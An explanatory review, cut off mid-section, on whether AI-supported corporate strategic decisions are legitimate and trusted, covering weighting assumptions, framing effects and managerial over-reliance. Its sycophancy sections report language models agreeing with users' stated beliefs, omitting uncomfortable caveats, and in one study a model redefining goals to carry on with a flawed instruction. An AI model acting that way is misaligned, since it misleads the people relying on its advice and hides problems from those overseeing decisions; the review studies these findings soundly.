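# Legitimacy of strategic decisions made with AI support, and the part that human judgement plays in stakeholder trust

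## What legitimacy and trust mean when AI supports a strategic decision

Company leaders use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide which sites to close, which markets to enter and which jobs to cut. An AI system may forecast demand, score the options or draft the paper that a board reads before it votes. A decision is AI-supported if an AI system frames, scores, ranks or recommends options and people then formally make the decision. Its stakeholders are the people it affects and the people the organisation depends on, such as employees, customers, investors and local communities.

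A common claim is that strategic decisions made with AI support are legitimate only if managers question the AI's output and its built-in assumptions, and that managers who rely on it blindly will lose their stakeholders' trust once harm follows. The worry behind this claim is widespread in the business press. *The Hidden Risk in AI-Supported Decisions* (Zackrison, 2026) argues that bad data is less dangerous than reasoning that nobody examines because it looks clear and confident. An article on IT-Online, a technology news site, warns that managers may gradually stop questioning recommendations that look plausible.

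*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes a case in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, yet the caveats can be lost along the way, so that the executive commits the company on grounds that are no longer visible. Hill wants executives to be able to challenge the analysis and to answer for the result. Hill has not tested this theory, and concedes that analysts and advisers stood between executives and the evidence long before AI did, and that human judgement is not necessarily better than the AI's.

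The common claim bundles together several smaller ones:

1. AI recommendations contain assumptions that can change which option comes out on top.
2. Managers often accept these recommendations without examining them.
3. Managers who do examine them reach better decisions.
4. Examination turns a person's approval into more than a signature, and leaves somebody who can give reasons for the decision.
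5. Stakeholders regard a decision as more legitimate when managers have questioned the AI.
6. After harm, stakeholders withdraw trust from managers who relied on the AI blindly, and would have kept more of it had those managers asked questions.

Each of these can be true or false on its own. Questioning might reassure the public without improving decisions, or improve them in ways that no outsider notices. The word "only" makes the claim strong, since a single rightful decision that nobody questioned would refute it.

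### Strategic decisions

A strategic decision is a choice that commits much of an organisation's resources, is hard to reverse and affects whole groups of people. Management scholars do not fully agree on which feature matters most. Eisenhardt and Zbaracki's 1992 review, summarised in AcaWiki's *Strategic decision making*, emphasised importance: top managers take such decisions infrequently, and the organisation's survival may depend on them. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* instead proposes interdependence between a strategic choice and the firm's other current choices, its later choices and the choices of other firms. Irreversibility is part of the link to later choices, and *Defining Strategic Decisions* quotes a 2017 article by Van den Steen as saying that commitment and irreversibility are the only characteristics researchers have explicitly tied to strategic decisions.

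Most experiments on AI and legitimacy concern decisions about one person, such as whether to approve a loan, rather than strategic decisions. A refused applicant can often ask the bank to reconsider. The bank makes thousands of similar loans and sees within a few years which borrowers repay, so it can calculate an error rate and compare its software with its loan officers. However, it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

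Closing a plant is different on each count. It affects hundreds of workers at once, along with suppliers and the town, and what harms them may help the staff of the plant that stays open. Those affected rarely have anybody to appeal to, and by the time an appeal succeeded the company might have sold the machinery. There is also no quick test of whether the choice was correct, because nobody observes what would have happened if the company had closed the other plant, and a poor result three years later could reflect a bad decision or a recession. A manager who doubts a credit score can check it against past loans, but one who doubts a ranking of sites may have little to check it against and has to argue about the assumptions instead.

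### Legitimacy

Most research starts from the definition in *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), which describes legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of some social system. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a later chapter that Suchman co-wrote, defines legitimacy by appropriateness alone, because "desirable" invites confusion with status and reputation. The change matters for strategic decisions because many of them hurt somebody, and a worker who hates a redundancy plan can still regard it as legitimate.

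Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy:

- Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the self-interest of the audience. Early carmakers gained it by winning endurance contests, which showed buyers that the cars worked.
- Moral legitimacy rests on approval of the conduct itself. Some environmentally concerned customers withheld it from Exxon, Shell and BP after the *Exxon Valdez*, Brent Spar and Deepwater Horizon incidents, and refused to buy from them.
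- Cognitive legitimacy rests on people finding something understandable or taking it for granted. Deephouse and colleagues recall the saying from the 1960s that no one ever lost their job by buying IBM. IBM was the standard choice, and a manager who bought anything else had to explain why.

A decision can have some of these kinds of legitimacy and lack others. Investors may welcome an AI-supported closure because it raises profits, while employees think it was wrong to leave length of service out of the ranking. The IBM example also suggests that if AI advice becomes the taken-for-granted basis for strategy, managers who depart from it may have to justify their choice, rather than those who follow it. Cognitive legitimacy would then discourage the questioning that is necessary according to the common claim.

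Deephouse and colleagues describe a model by Tost in which individuals mostly accept what is treated as legitimate around them until a shock makes them actively reassess it. On this account, stakeholders may show no interest in how managers used an AI system until something goes wrong, which fits the part of the claim about harm. *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy* (Siraz, 2022) uses the term conditional legitimacy for a positive judgement that imposes constraints. For example, a union might accept an AI ranking of sites provided that managers visit each site before they choose.

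All of this concerns perceived legitimacy, the degree to which people regard a decision as proper and acceptable, whether or not they like it. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision is rightful by some moral standard, whatever people think of it. A company may win acceptance for a decision it had no right to make by inventing a story about careful human review, or fail to win acceptance for a sound decision it made scrupulously. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) surveyed people about algorithmic decisions on individuals. They state that they measure perceptions and do not set out to defend the practice morally.

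The common claim often doesn't distinguish between these two meanings. As a normative claim, it means that managers owe it to the people affected to examine the grounds for a decision, and no survey can settle whether that is right. As a claim about perceptions, it can be tested, but it depends on what stakeholders can see, and they seldom see a manager question a model.

### Trust

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to be able, well-meaning and honest. This idea comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which adds that people who trust accept this vulnerability whether or not they can monitor or control the other party. In this model, trust rests on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a finance director may be trusted on forecasts but not on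 how to treat people. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. A manager who always puts profit first is consistent, but lacks integrity in the eyes of workers who reject that principle.

The three can vary independently, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. Blind reliance on AI could therefore damage trust in several ways. Leaders who cannot explain why the system ranked a site last look incompetent. If nobody checked a list that put 400 people out of work, the leaders look indifferent. They also look dishonest if the company had promised that people would review the list.

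Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. Employees who carry out a restructuring because they have nowhere else to go are cooperating, but this doesn't show that they trust management. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the reaction and so won't risk bringing any. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust assumes that the trusted party seems to act with a will of its own, so it fits employees' attitudes to management better than managers' attitudes to software. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) also uses "trust" for expectations about an AI system's competence, but distinguishes it from reliance, which is whether and how people use the system's outputs.

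Stakeholders can consider a decision legitimate and still distrust the managers who made it. Suppose a company closes a plant after following the law, consulting the union and applying criteria it had published in advance. The workers may accept that the decision was proper but think that management does not care about them, in which case they will turn down an offer of deferred pay. The reverse also happens. If a popular founder shuts down a division without the board vote that company rules require, the staff may still trust the founder while thinking that the founder had no right to do it. A finding that people consider AI-supported decisions less legitimate is therefore not enough to conclude that they trust the managers less.

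### Fair procedure and bad results

Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. The psychologist Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divides it into fair decision-making, which includes neutrality and giving people a voice, and fair treatment of the person, which includes respect. Tyler's best-known finding, from research on legal authorities and as summarised by Martin and Waldman, is that even people who came out worse off were willing to comply if they thought the process fair. *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy* explains that fair procedures build up an authority's legitimacy, which makes people readier to accept its rules and decisions. MacCoun (2005), reviewing three decades of such research, adds that people care about process even when the process they want is slow or costly.

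Kim and Mauborgne (1993), in *Procedural Justice, Attitudes, and Subsidiary Top Management Compliance*, collected data in two stages from the heads of multinational companies' subsidiaries and found that procedural justice made these managers more likely to comply with head office's strategic decisions. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Making Global Strategies Work*, a fair process includes a right for subsidiaries to challenge head office's views and an explanation of the final decision. In an experiment with existing management teams, Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza found that considering members' input, and letting it influence the decision, made the procedure seem fairer, which increased both commitment to the decision and trust in the leader.

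Kim and Mauborgne (2003) describe in *Fair Process* how a company, Elco, introduced a new system of work at two plants. At one, rumours of layoffs spread, trust collapsed and fights broke out on the shop floor. At the other, High Park, managers held plant-wide meetings to explain why the system was needed and asked employees to help design it, and the resistance the managers had expected never came. The comparison is imperfect because Elco came to High Park after failing at the first plant, but it shows employees reacting to how a decision about their whole site was made.

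How far this carries over to a closure is uncertain. The subsidiary heads and team members were insiders who kept their posts and had a part in the process. *Governing amid Diversity* notes another limit: almost all the procedural justice studies it reviews dealt with local authorities whom people had met in person. Few workers affected by a closure have met the board.

Tyler's research also does not fully support the common claim. *What Is Procedural Justice?* includes opportunities to correct errors and an absence of bias among its criteria of fair procedure, and a manager who questions an AI recommendation may serve both. But by Tyler's standard, an important part of fairness is giving the people affected a voice, and a board could question a model for weeks without hearing from one employee.

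### How boards and executives use AI in late 2026

AI still seems to play a modest part in strategy at most companies. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI, most commonly to generate text. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours. In the version published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, one quarter of the executives reported no use. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that more than half of firms had invested in AI, while many smaller ones were only beginning to. Use was already rising when Yotzov and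 colleagues ran their survey, so the figures for December 2026 are probably higher. The 1.5 hours covers every purpose, from drafting emails to planning an acquisition, so it does not measure how often AI shapes a strategic choice.

For boards, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), a *Fortune* article, quotes an executive at IQ-EQ, which administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, as saying that AI mostly summarises board papers and tidies up minutes. Some boards go further. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board, reportedly to plan agendas and do analysis before meetings. One chief executive has AI play an activist investor, and a director at another company asks it to argue against every proposed acquisition. Both use AI to question the people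 making decisions, a use that the common claim doesn't cover.

Boards very rarely give an AI system a vote. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave one to a system called SKAI in 2025. SKAI has stayed on the board as a pilot, although the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law. Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, and 49% of the directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make.

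Even light use of AI can have a considerable influence on a decision. Directors who read a summary instead of a 300-page pack depend on what the system included, and Hill counts selecting evidence and summarising disagreement as ways AI takes part in forming a judgement, even when it makes no recommendation.

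## How assumptions enter an AI recommendation

An embedded assumption is a choice about goals, data, weights or wording that shapes an AI system's output before a manager sees it. The common claim holds only if a different but equally reasonable choice would sometimes change which option the system recommends. A small invented example shows how easily this can happen.

### A bank closes a branch

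A bank must close one of two branches. Its software rates each branch from 0 to 1 on profit and on local need, and then computes

score = w × profit + (1 − w) × local need

The weight w, also between 0 and 1, sets how much profit counts. The bank keeps the branch with the higher score. Branch A earns little but serves many people who would struggle without it. Branch B earns more but is in a place that needs it less.

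| | Profit | Local need | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6w |
| Branch B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.3w |

The scores are equal when 0.9 − 0.6w = 0.2 + 0.3w, which gives w = 7/9, or about 0.78. Above that value A closes, and below it B closes. At w = 0.75, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.425, so B closes and its staff and customers bear the loss. If w rises to 0.80 and nothing about either branch changes, A scores 0.42 and B scores 0.44, so A closes and its staff and customers bear the loss instead.

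The weight can change which branch closes only because each branch is better on one of the two measures. If A beat B on both profit and need, A would stay open whatever the weight. Somebody who thinks profit and need should count about equally doesn't need an exact value for w, because B closes at any value below 0.78.

### From question to recommendation

The weight is one of several places where a value judgement enters. The bank made an earlier one by asking which of two branches to close. If it had asked how to save the same amount of money, it could have considered shorter hours at both branches or premises shared with a post office, but the formula cannot produce either answer. Dobra-Kiel's World Economic Forum commentary, *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), points out that a person can test three options rigorously and never ask whether they were the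 right three.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI affects this framing step. *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*, the registered design of one trial, describes a class exercise in which MBA students read a short case about a firm with falling profits, explained the decline and listed strategic options. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports that, among 305 students, help from a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) increased the number of options. The options were also less focused when students had this help while formulating the problem, but not when they had it only later. The researchers suggest that the model's early suggestions anchored the students' search. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, an experiment in which 348 people evaluated startups, using a language model changed how people represented the problem but had no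 significant effect on how well they predicted outcomes. So AI help can change what people think the problem is, but it's not clear that this makes their judgement worse.

After framing the decision, the bank chooses how to measure "local need". It could use visits to the branch, the number of customers who do not bank online, or the distance to the next cash machine. Counting visits favours shopkeepers who pay in their takings every day, while counting offline customers favours elderly people who come once a month. Suppose that counting visits lowers A's need score from 0.9 to 0.5 and leaves B's unchanged. The switching point then drops from 0.78 to 0.6, and a bank that uses a weight of 0.7 closes A instead of B.

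Then somebody selects the data. If the bank cut branch A's opening hours two years ago, visits will be low partly because of the bank's own decision. Customers who gave up and left do not appear in the records. The analyst has to decide whether to look for them, which is a judgement about whose losses are worth measuring.

Besides picking w, analysts decide how to scale and combine the scores. They often rescale them so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0. With only two branches, A would then have 0 for profit and 1 for need, B would have the reverse, and the recommendation would switch at w = 0.5. At w = 0.6 the bank closes B on the original scale and A on the new one, though the analyst may have regarded the rescaling as routine. Adding the two scores assumes that enough profit can make up for any amount of need. A bank that believes no town should lose its last source of cash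 would set a minimum instead. And if the software learned w from the bank's past closures, it will repeat the priorities of the managers who decided them.

If a manager passes the figures to a language model, the wording of the prompt sets some of the weighting. Asking "Which closure best protects our profitability?" sets w close to 1 without mentioning a number. Where a prompt leaves the priorities open, the model may fill them in. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a case about a company whose constitution banned features that make users psychologically dependent, while its new investor demanded as much daily use as possible. Gemini recommended safeguards for users because the constitution had to override the investor's demand. Many people would share that priority, but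 nobody in the case had set it. Gemini also relied on the "likely outcomes" of a coming summit about which the prompt gave no details. When management experts supplied the missing answers, Gemini recommended the same action, this time on grounds that people had chosen.

Assumptions also enter at the last step, when the result is presented. "Close A (0.42 against 0.44)" looks like a measurement. The same analysis also supports the wording "close A if profit matters more than three and a half times as much as local need, and otherwise close B", which leaves the value judgement to the board. Whoever designs the report decides which version the directors read.

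### Facts, values and the questions that expose them

Some of these assumptions are factual, so evidence can correct them. The bank can check A's profit figure against its accounts and use earlier closures to estimate roughly how many customers will switch to its app. Data cannot show that 0.75 is the correct weight and 0.80 a mistake, because the weight is a value assumption. Evidence can still influence the choice of weight. A director who learns that A's customers live 20 miles from the next branch may want to give need more weight, but only because the director already cares about access to cash.

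Many assumptions combine a factual claim with a choice. For example, "A's local need is 0.9" depends on a count, which may be wrong, and on a decision about what to count. Such assumptions may be the easiest to miss because they look like plain facts.

The distinction affects who should question an assumption. An analyst is usually better placed than a director to find an error in the profit figures, but has no special authority to decide how much a town's access to cash is worth. If the bank lets the analyst set w, someone without a mandate makes the choice that determines who is harmed.

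To discover all this, a manager at the bank would have to ask:

- Who decided that one of these two branches must close, and what other ways of saving money did they drop?
- What exactly do "profit" and "local need" measure, and over what period?
- Who is missing from the data?
- What is w, who chose it, and why?
- At what weight does the recommendation switch to the other branch?
- Did anybody rescale the scores, and does the result survive without that?
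- Can enough profit make up for any level of need?
- What did the prompt ask for, and which priorities did the model supply by itself?
- What did the final report leave out?

The question about the switching point is especially useful because a manager can ask it without having a view on the right weight. If the recommendation switches at 0.78 and the software uses 0.80, the recommendation depends on a judgement that the manager might not share. None of the questions requires technical training, but several require access to the formula, which a supplier may refuse to give. Managers often don't ask these questions, for reasons discussed in the next section.

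### Health spending in place of health need

The best-known demonstration that a choice of target can do harm comes from American health care, where health systems use commercial software to identify patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) and found that, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Programs of this type affected millions of patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

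The software ranked Black patients as needing less care than equally sick patients because it used the predicted cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them at the same level of sickness. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that convenient stand-ins that seem to work well can be an important source of bias in many contexts.

A manager who checked only whether the program predicted costs accurately could have found nothing wrong, because even a perfect forecast of spending would have reproduced the gap in access. To find the problem, somebody had to ask what the score was for and make a judgement about aims. Cost would have been the right target for an insurer that only wanted to predict its future bills, and the score was unfair only in light of its stated purpose of helping sick people.

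The mechanism applies quite directly to strategy, because a company that ranks sites by sales or visits is also using a convenient number instead of something harder to measure. It is harder to detect with the same method, since a bank with two branches has no large set of past cases in which such a pattern would appear.

### Language models and the wording of the question

A manager cannot look up how much weight each goal carries in a language model's strategic advice. The model's priorities come from its training and the prompt, so researchers have to infer them by changing the prompt and seeing how the answer changes.

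*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wording changes a model's advice, using 240 invented decisions about health, finance, careers and legal or consumer rights. Each decision had two versions, which described the same odds either as a gain ("60% chance of success") or as a loss ("40% chance of not succeeding"). GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B had to answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed in 32.4% of pairs, from about 22% for Qwen3 to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33%. Chance variation doesn't explain this, because in a follow-up with three of the models, repeating a question in the same wording gave a different answer only about 7% of the time.

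However, the answer flipped between yes and no in just 0.63% of pairs. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" when the prompt described a gain to "no" when it described a loss. A board could therefore receive a paper that advises against a project instead of one that calls for more work. The gap in how risky the models rated the action was about five times as large at a 20% chance of success as at 80%, which may matter for strategy because companies sometimes pursue projects that are unlikely to succeed.

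Wording can have much larger effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflicted. One version stressed personal risk and the other stressed cooperation. The models chose the same option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. Because the result comes from a single problem with such contrasting wording, it shows that an effect this large is possible, not that it is typical. But a closure also involves conflicting interests, and a prompt about it can stress the company's exposure or the community's loss.

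*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* reports a simple remedy, which is to state both the chance of success and the chance of failure in the prompt. This cut the share of answers that changed with the framing from 34.2% to 6.7%, while an instruction to look past the framing cut it only to 22.8%. Zhang and colleagues warn that consistent advice can still be bad advice. Their scenarios also concern personal choices with stated odds, whereas a company entering a market rarely knows the odds, and stating an invented probability both ways would not make it more reliable.

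### Agreement with the user

Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *FramingQA* (2026) distinguishes this from framing. If a chief executive asks "Why is A the right branch to close?", the question presupposes that A is the right choice, and the model may reason from that assumption. If the chief executive writes "I think we should close A", the model may agree because the user has stated that opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an earlier finding that a plain statement of opinion led models from seven families to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

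An AI can agree with its user in ways that are less obvious than flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several, including leaving out uncomfortable caveats, matching the user's level of certainty and deferring to the user when criticism is due. Leaving out caveats seems the most dangerous for a board, since directors can't respond to a caveat they haven't seen.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues, whose study is again the closest to strategy, gave flawed instructions to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One instruction was to fabricate the cause of an incident for a customer report, and every model except DeepSeek refused. Another was to move half of a product's customers to a new format without losing any sales of the old one. Gemini and Claude objected, GPT-5.1 identified the problem but redefined the goals so that it could continue, and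 DeepSeek complied. Only Claude objected to the last instruction, which defined "broad market adoption" of a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide as 100 users in the first month.

The test used only one scenario for each kind of flaw, so its results can't be used to rank the models, and newer versions have since replaced several of them. The results are still suggestive. Most of the models caught a lie, and half clearly objected to an arithmetical impossibility, but three out of four accepted a badly chosen target, the kind of assumption that caused the harm in the health care case. The same models did well when told to look for problems. Given a list of four types of ambiguity and told to find three in each business case, they identified between 83% and 96% of them. A manager may therefore learn more by asking a model to list the assumptions in a plan than by asking whether the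 plan is good.

The best test so far suggests that sycophantic advice does not entrench whatever executives already want. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made economic decisions, such as investing money or forecasting a company's earnings. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first chatted for about three minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chat. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that they would move apart. Instructing the AI to be more supportive weakened this effect, but still didn't drive people further apart than no chat at all.

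Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery, discount it and learn from the rest. This is plausible for one person using a chatbot, but it may not hold inside a company. Directors who read an AI-drafted paper often do not know which option the person who wrote the prompt favoured, so they cannot tell how much to discount. The participants in the study also had little at stake, unlike an executive who has already argued for a merger in public.

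*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that sycophancy is closely connected to the proper use of information in a prompt, so training models to agree less risks making them less responsive to what users tell them. It also finds that when a prompt contains both the user's belief and a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models more often agree with the source. Managers can use this by including the strongest evidence against their own view in the prompt.

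### Similar advice for every firm

Firms that get their assumptions from the same few models may all make the same mistake. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study in which a team led by Esade Business School asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between pairs of strategies in 15,000 simulations. The choices included whether to pursue long-term or short-term growth, and whether to use technology to support workers or replace them. The models usually chose the same, more fashionable option whatever the firm's situation, and in many cases they still did so after the researchers reworded the prompt. The researchers attribute this to the positive or negative associations that terms such as "augmentation" have in the training text.

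A model's answers can depend heavily on how a prompt describes a risk and still favour the same side of a familiar management debate, so this need not conflict with the evidence on framing. In the branch example, every bank would then share the same hidden w.

Researchers disagree about how much models converge in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that even different models often give highly similar answers to open-ended questions. In its main example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers reportedly fell into two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest contained many different ideas rather than forming a second group. They also found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different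 ideas passed the original test for similarity because they answered the same prompt, and that better prompting produced more variety. Some excess similarity remained, and nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, likewise found that entries to programming contests had grown more alike in their literal code but not in their approach. Two companies' strategy papers might therefore sound the same but recommend different things. These objections are weaker against the Esade result, which was based on choices rather than wording.

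Convergence on the same advice can do harm even when the advice is good. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that overall welfare can fall when every firm adopts the same algorithm, even if it beats every alternative each firm has, because all the firms then make the same errors. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two firms that hire from the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. CVs and reference letters are equally informative. If one firm's AI reads CVs and the other's reads letters, 73% of each firm's recruits are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same type of document.

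Two banks in the same town could each use an AI model to decide whether to keep their local branch. Each model counts the other bank's branch as an alternative for customers, estimates that need is low and recommends closure. Both assumptions are true on the day of the decision, but if both banks follow the recommendations, the town loses both branches.

Firms have reasons to differ from each other. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies, which would not all pursue the compound that a shared algorithm ranked first, because only one could patent it. This assumes that somebody acts on the incentive, and language models seem to be poor at that. Ballestero and colleagues rewarded 16 models for giving a different answer from a copy of themselves, for instance when naming a city. The copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of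 people. Pairs of different models agreed less often, so firms may gain something by not all using the same model.

Accurate forecasts may not reveal a faulty assumption behind an AI recommendation. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models a market in which firms delegate strategic choices to AI. The market settles into a state where the systems accurately predict the outcomes of the strategies that firms actually follow. Managers then have grounds to trust forecasts for familiar strategies, but they have no results for strategies that nobody tried.

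## Why managers accept AI advice without questioning it

A manager at the bank could ask who chose the weight on profit and at what weight the recommendation would change, but many would approve the closure without asking. That can be sensible if the software is usually right and checking its advice takes weeks. Over-reliance is the narrower case of following wrong advice when the manager could have discovered the error. To demonstrate it, researchers have to know which advice was wrong, and some well-known studies of managers cannot establish that.

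### Following wrong answers

The clearest measurement comes from three experiments with 1,372 people in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Participants solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

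In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who had access to a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which it had the right answer and 31.5% of those for which it had the wrong one, so access to wrong advice was worse than no advice. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

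This is over-reliance in the strict sense, since anybody could have checked the answers with simple arithmetic. The implications for executives are less clear. They have more at stake than the participants did and have staff to help them, but they cannot check a plan to enter a market in half a minute.

Executives seem more inclined than their staff to defer to AI. In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI in their jobs. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other staff. The sample included only 503 executives, so the small difference between executives and managers could be due to chance, but the gap between both groups and other staff is too large for that.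 The survey left out people who don't use AI, so it probably overstates how common such trust is among all executives.

Peck notes that the survey measured stated trust, not whether executives follow AI advice on consequential decisions. The two are probably related, since in the first puzzle experiment the odds of following a wrong answer were about three and a half times as high for each standard deviation of extra trust in AI. However, Batchelder (2026) reports in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* that 81% of executives say they always or usually check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers, yet executives are 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubt. Contrary to the common claim that managers accept AI advice without questioning it, some executives apparently do question it and then use it anyway.

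Other surveys from the same summer suggest less deference. CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) report no signs of over-reliance among workers who use AI. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 97% of about 1,000 American workers said they turn to their own judgement or to colleagues before AI. That survey was done for a company that sells an AI résumé builder. Both surveys covered workers in general, not executives specifically. Surveys are also a poor way to detect over-reliance, because people who follow wrong advice usually believe it is right.

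### Authority and confidence

Managers sometimes accept advice because the adviser seems authoritative. In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, a study from before chatbots were common, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about investing in research and development. Advice from an AI system had a positive effect on the executives' choices and led them to rate the quality of the decision more highly. Keding and Meissner attribute this to the executives trusting the AI system more than a human adviser and thinking that using it made the decision process more structured.

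This experiment suggests that executives may consider a decision sounder merely because an AI system contributed to it. That matters for strategic decisions, which people often have to judge by how they were made. The scenario was invented and had no real outcome, so the experiment can't show that the executives followed bad advice, despite the word "overreliance" in the paper's title.

*Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), an article in *Harvard Business Review*, describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. They then either consulted ChatGPT or discussed the question with peers, and forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their second forecasts were less accurate than their first. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

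Since the managers all forecast the price of the same stock, Nvidia, the result on accuracy depends partly on how that price moved. If it had soared, the optimists would have been more accurate. The effect on confidence does not depend on the price. The comparison also leaves open whether using ChatGPT made the managers' judgement worse or talking to peers made it better, since peers can object to a forecast and make its author embarrassed to defend an extreme one.

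Some of the optimism may have come from the model. The 2024 study *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* gave GPT-4 the past returns of thousands of shares, and the model predicted an average return of 2.2% for the next month, which would compound to about 30% a year. Its forecasts were generally higher than past returns justified. However, GPT-4 was much better than executives at judging its own uncertainty. In earlier surveys, executives gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return, but the return fell inside them only 36% of the time. Managers therefore tend to be overconfident even before they consult an AI system.

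In *Beyond Black Boxes*, the largest experiment on strategy itself, AI made managers more confident whether or not it improved their answers. The study had 976 managers develop an answer to a strategic problem and then revise it. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4o, and others used a simplified version of Aristotle, a system in which several AI assistants guide the user through building and testing a theory of how the firm will create value. Managers in both AI groups became more confident and expected more success. With GPT-4o, the quality of their answers, as rated by experts, rose modestly on average, so part of the extra confidence was justified. With Aristotle, quality did not rise on average. Experienced managers produced better answers without becoming overconfident. Highly educated managers, such as those with PhDs, became more confident even though their answers did not improve.

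Practical experience may therefore offer some protection that education does not. But the managers were volunteers recruited online who worked on a set problem, and none of them faced the strategy's consequences.

### Explanations that persuade

In experiments, people have mostly been more likely to follow an AI system's advice when the system explains it, although explanations should make it easier for managers to spot mistakes.

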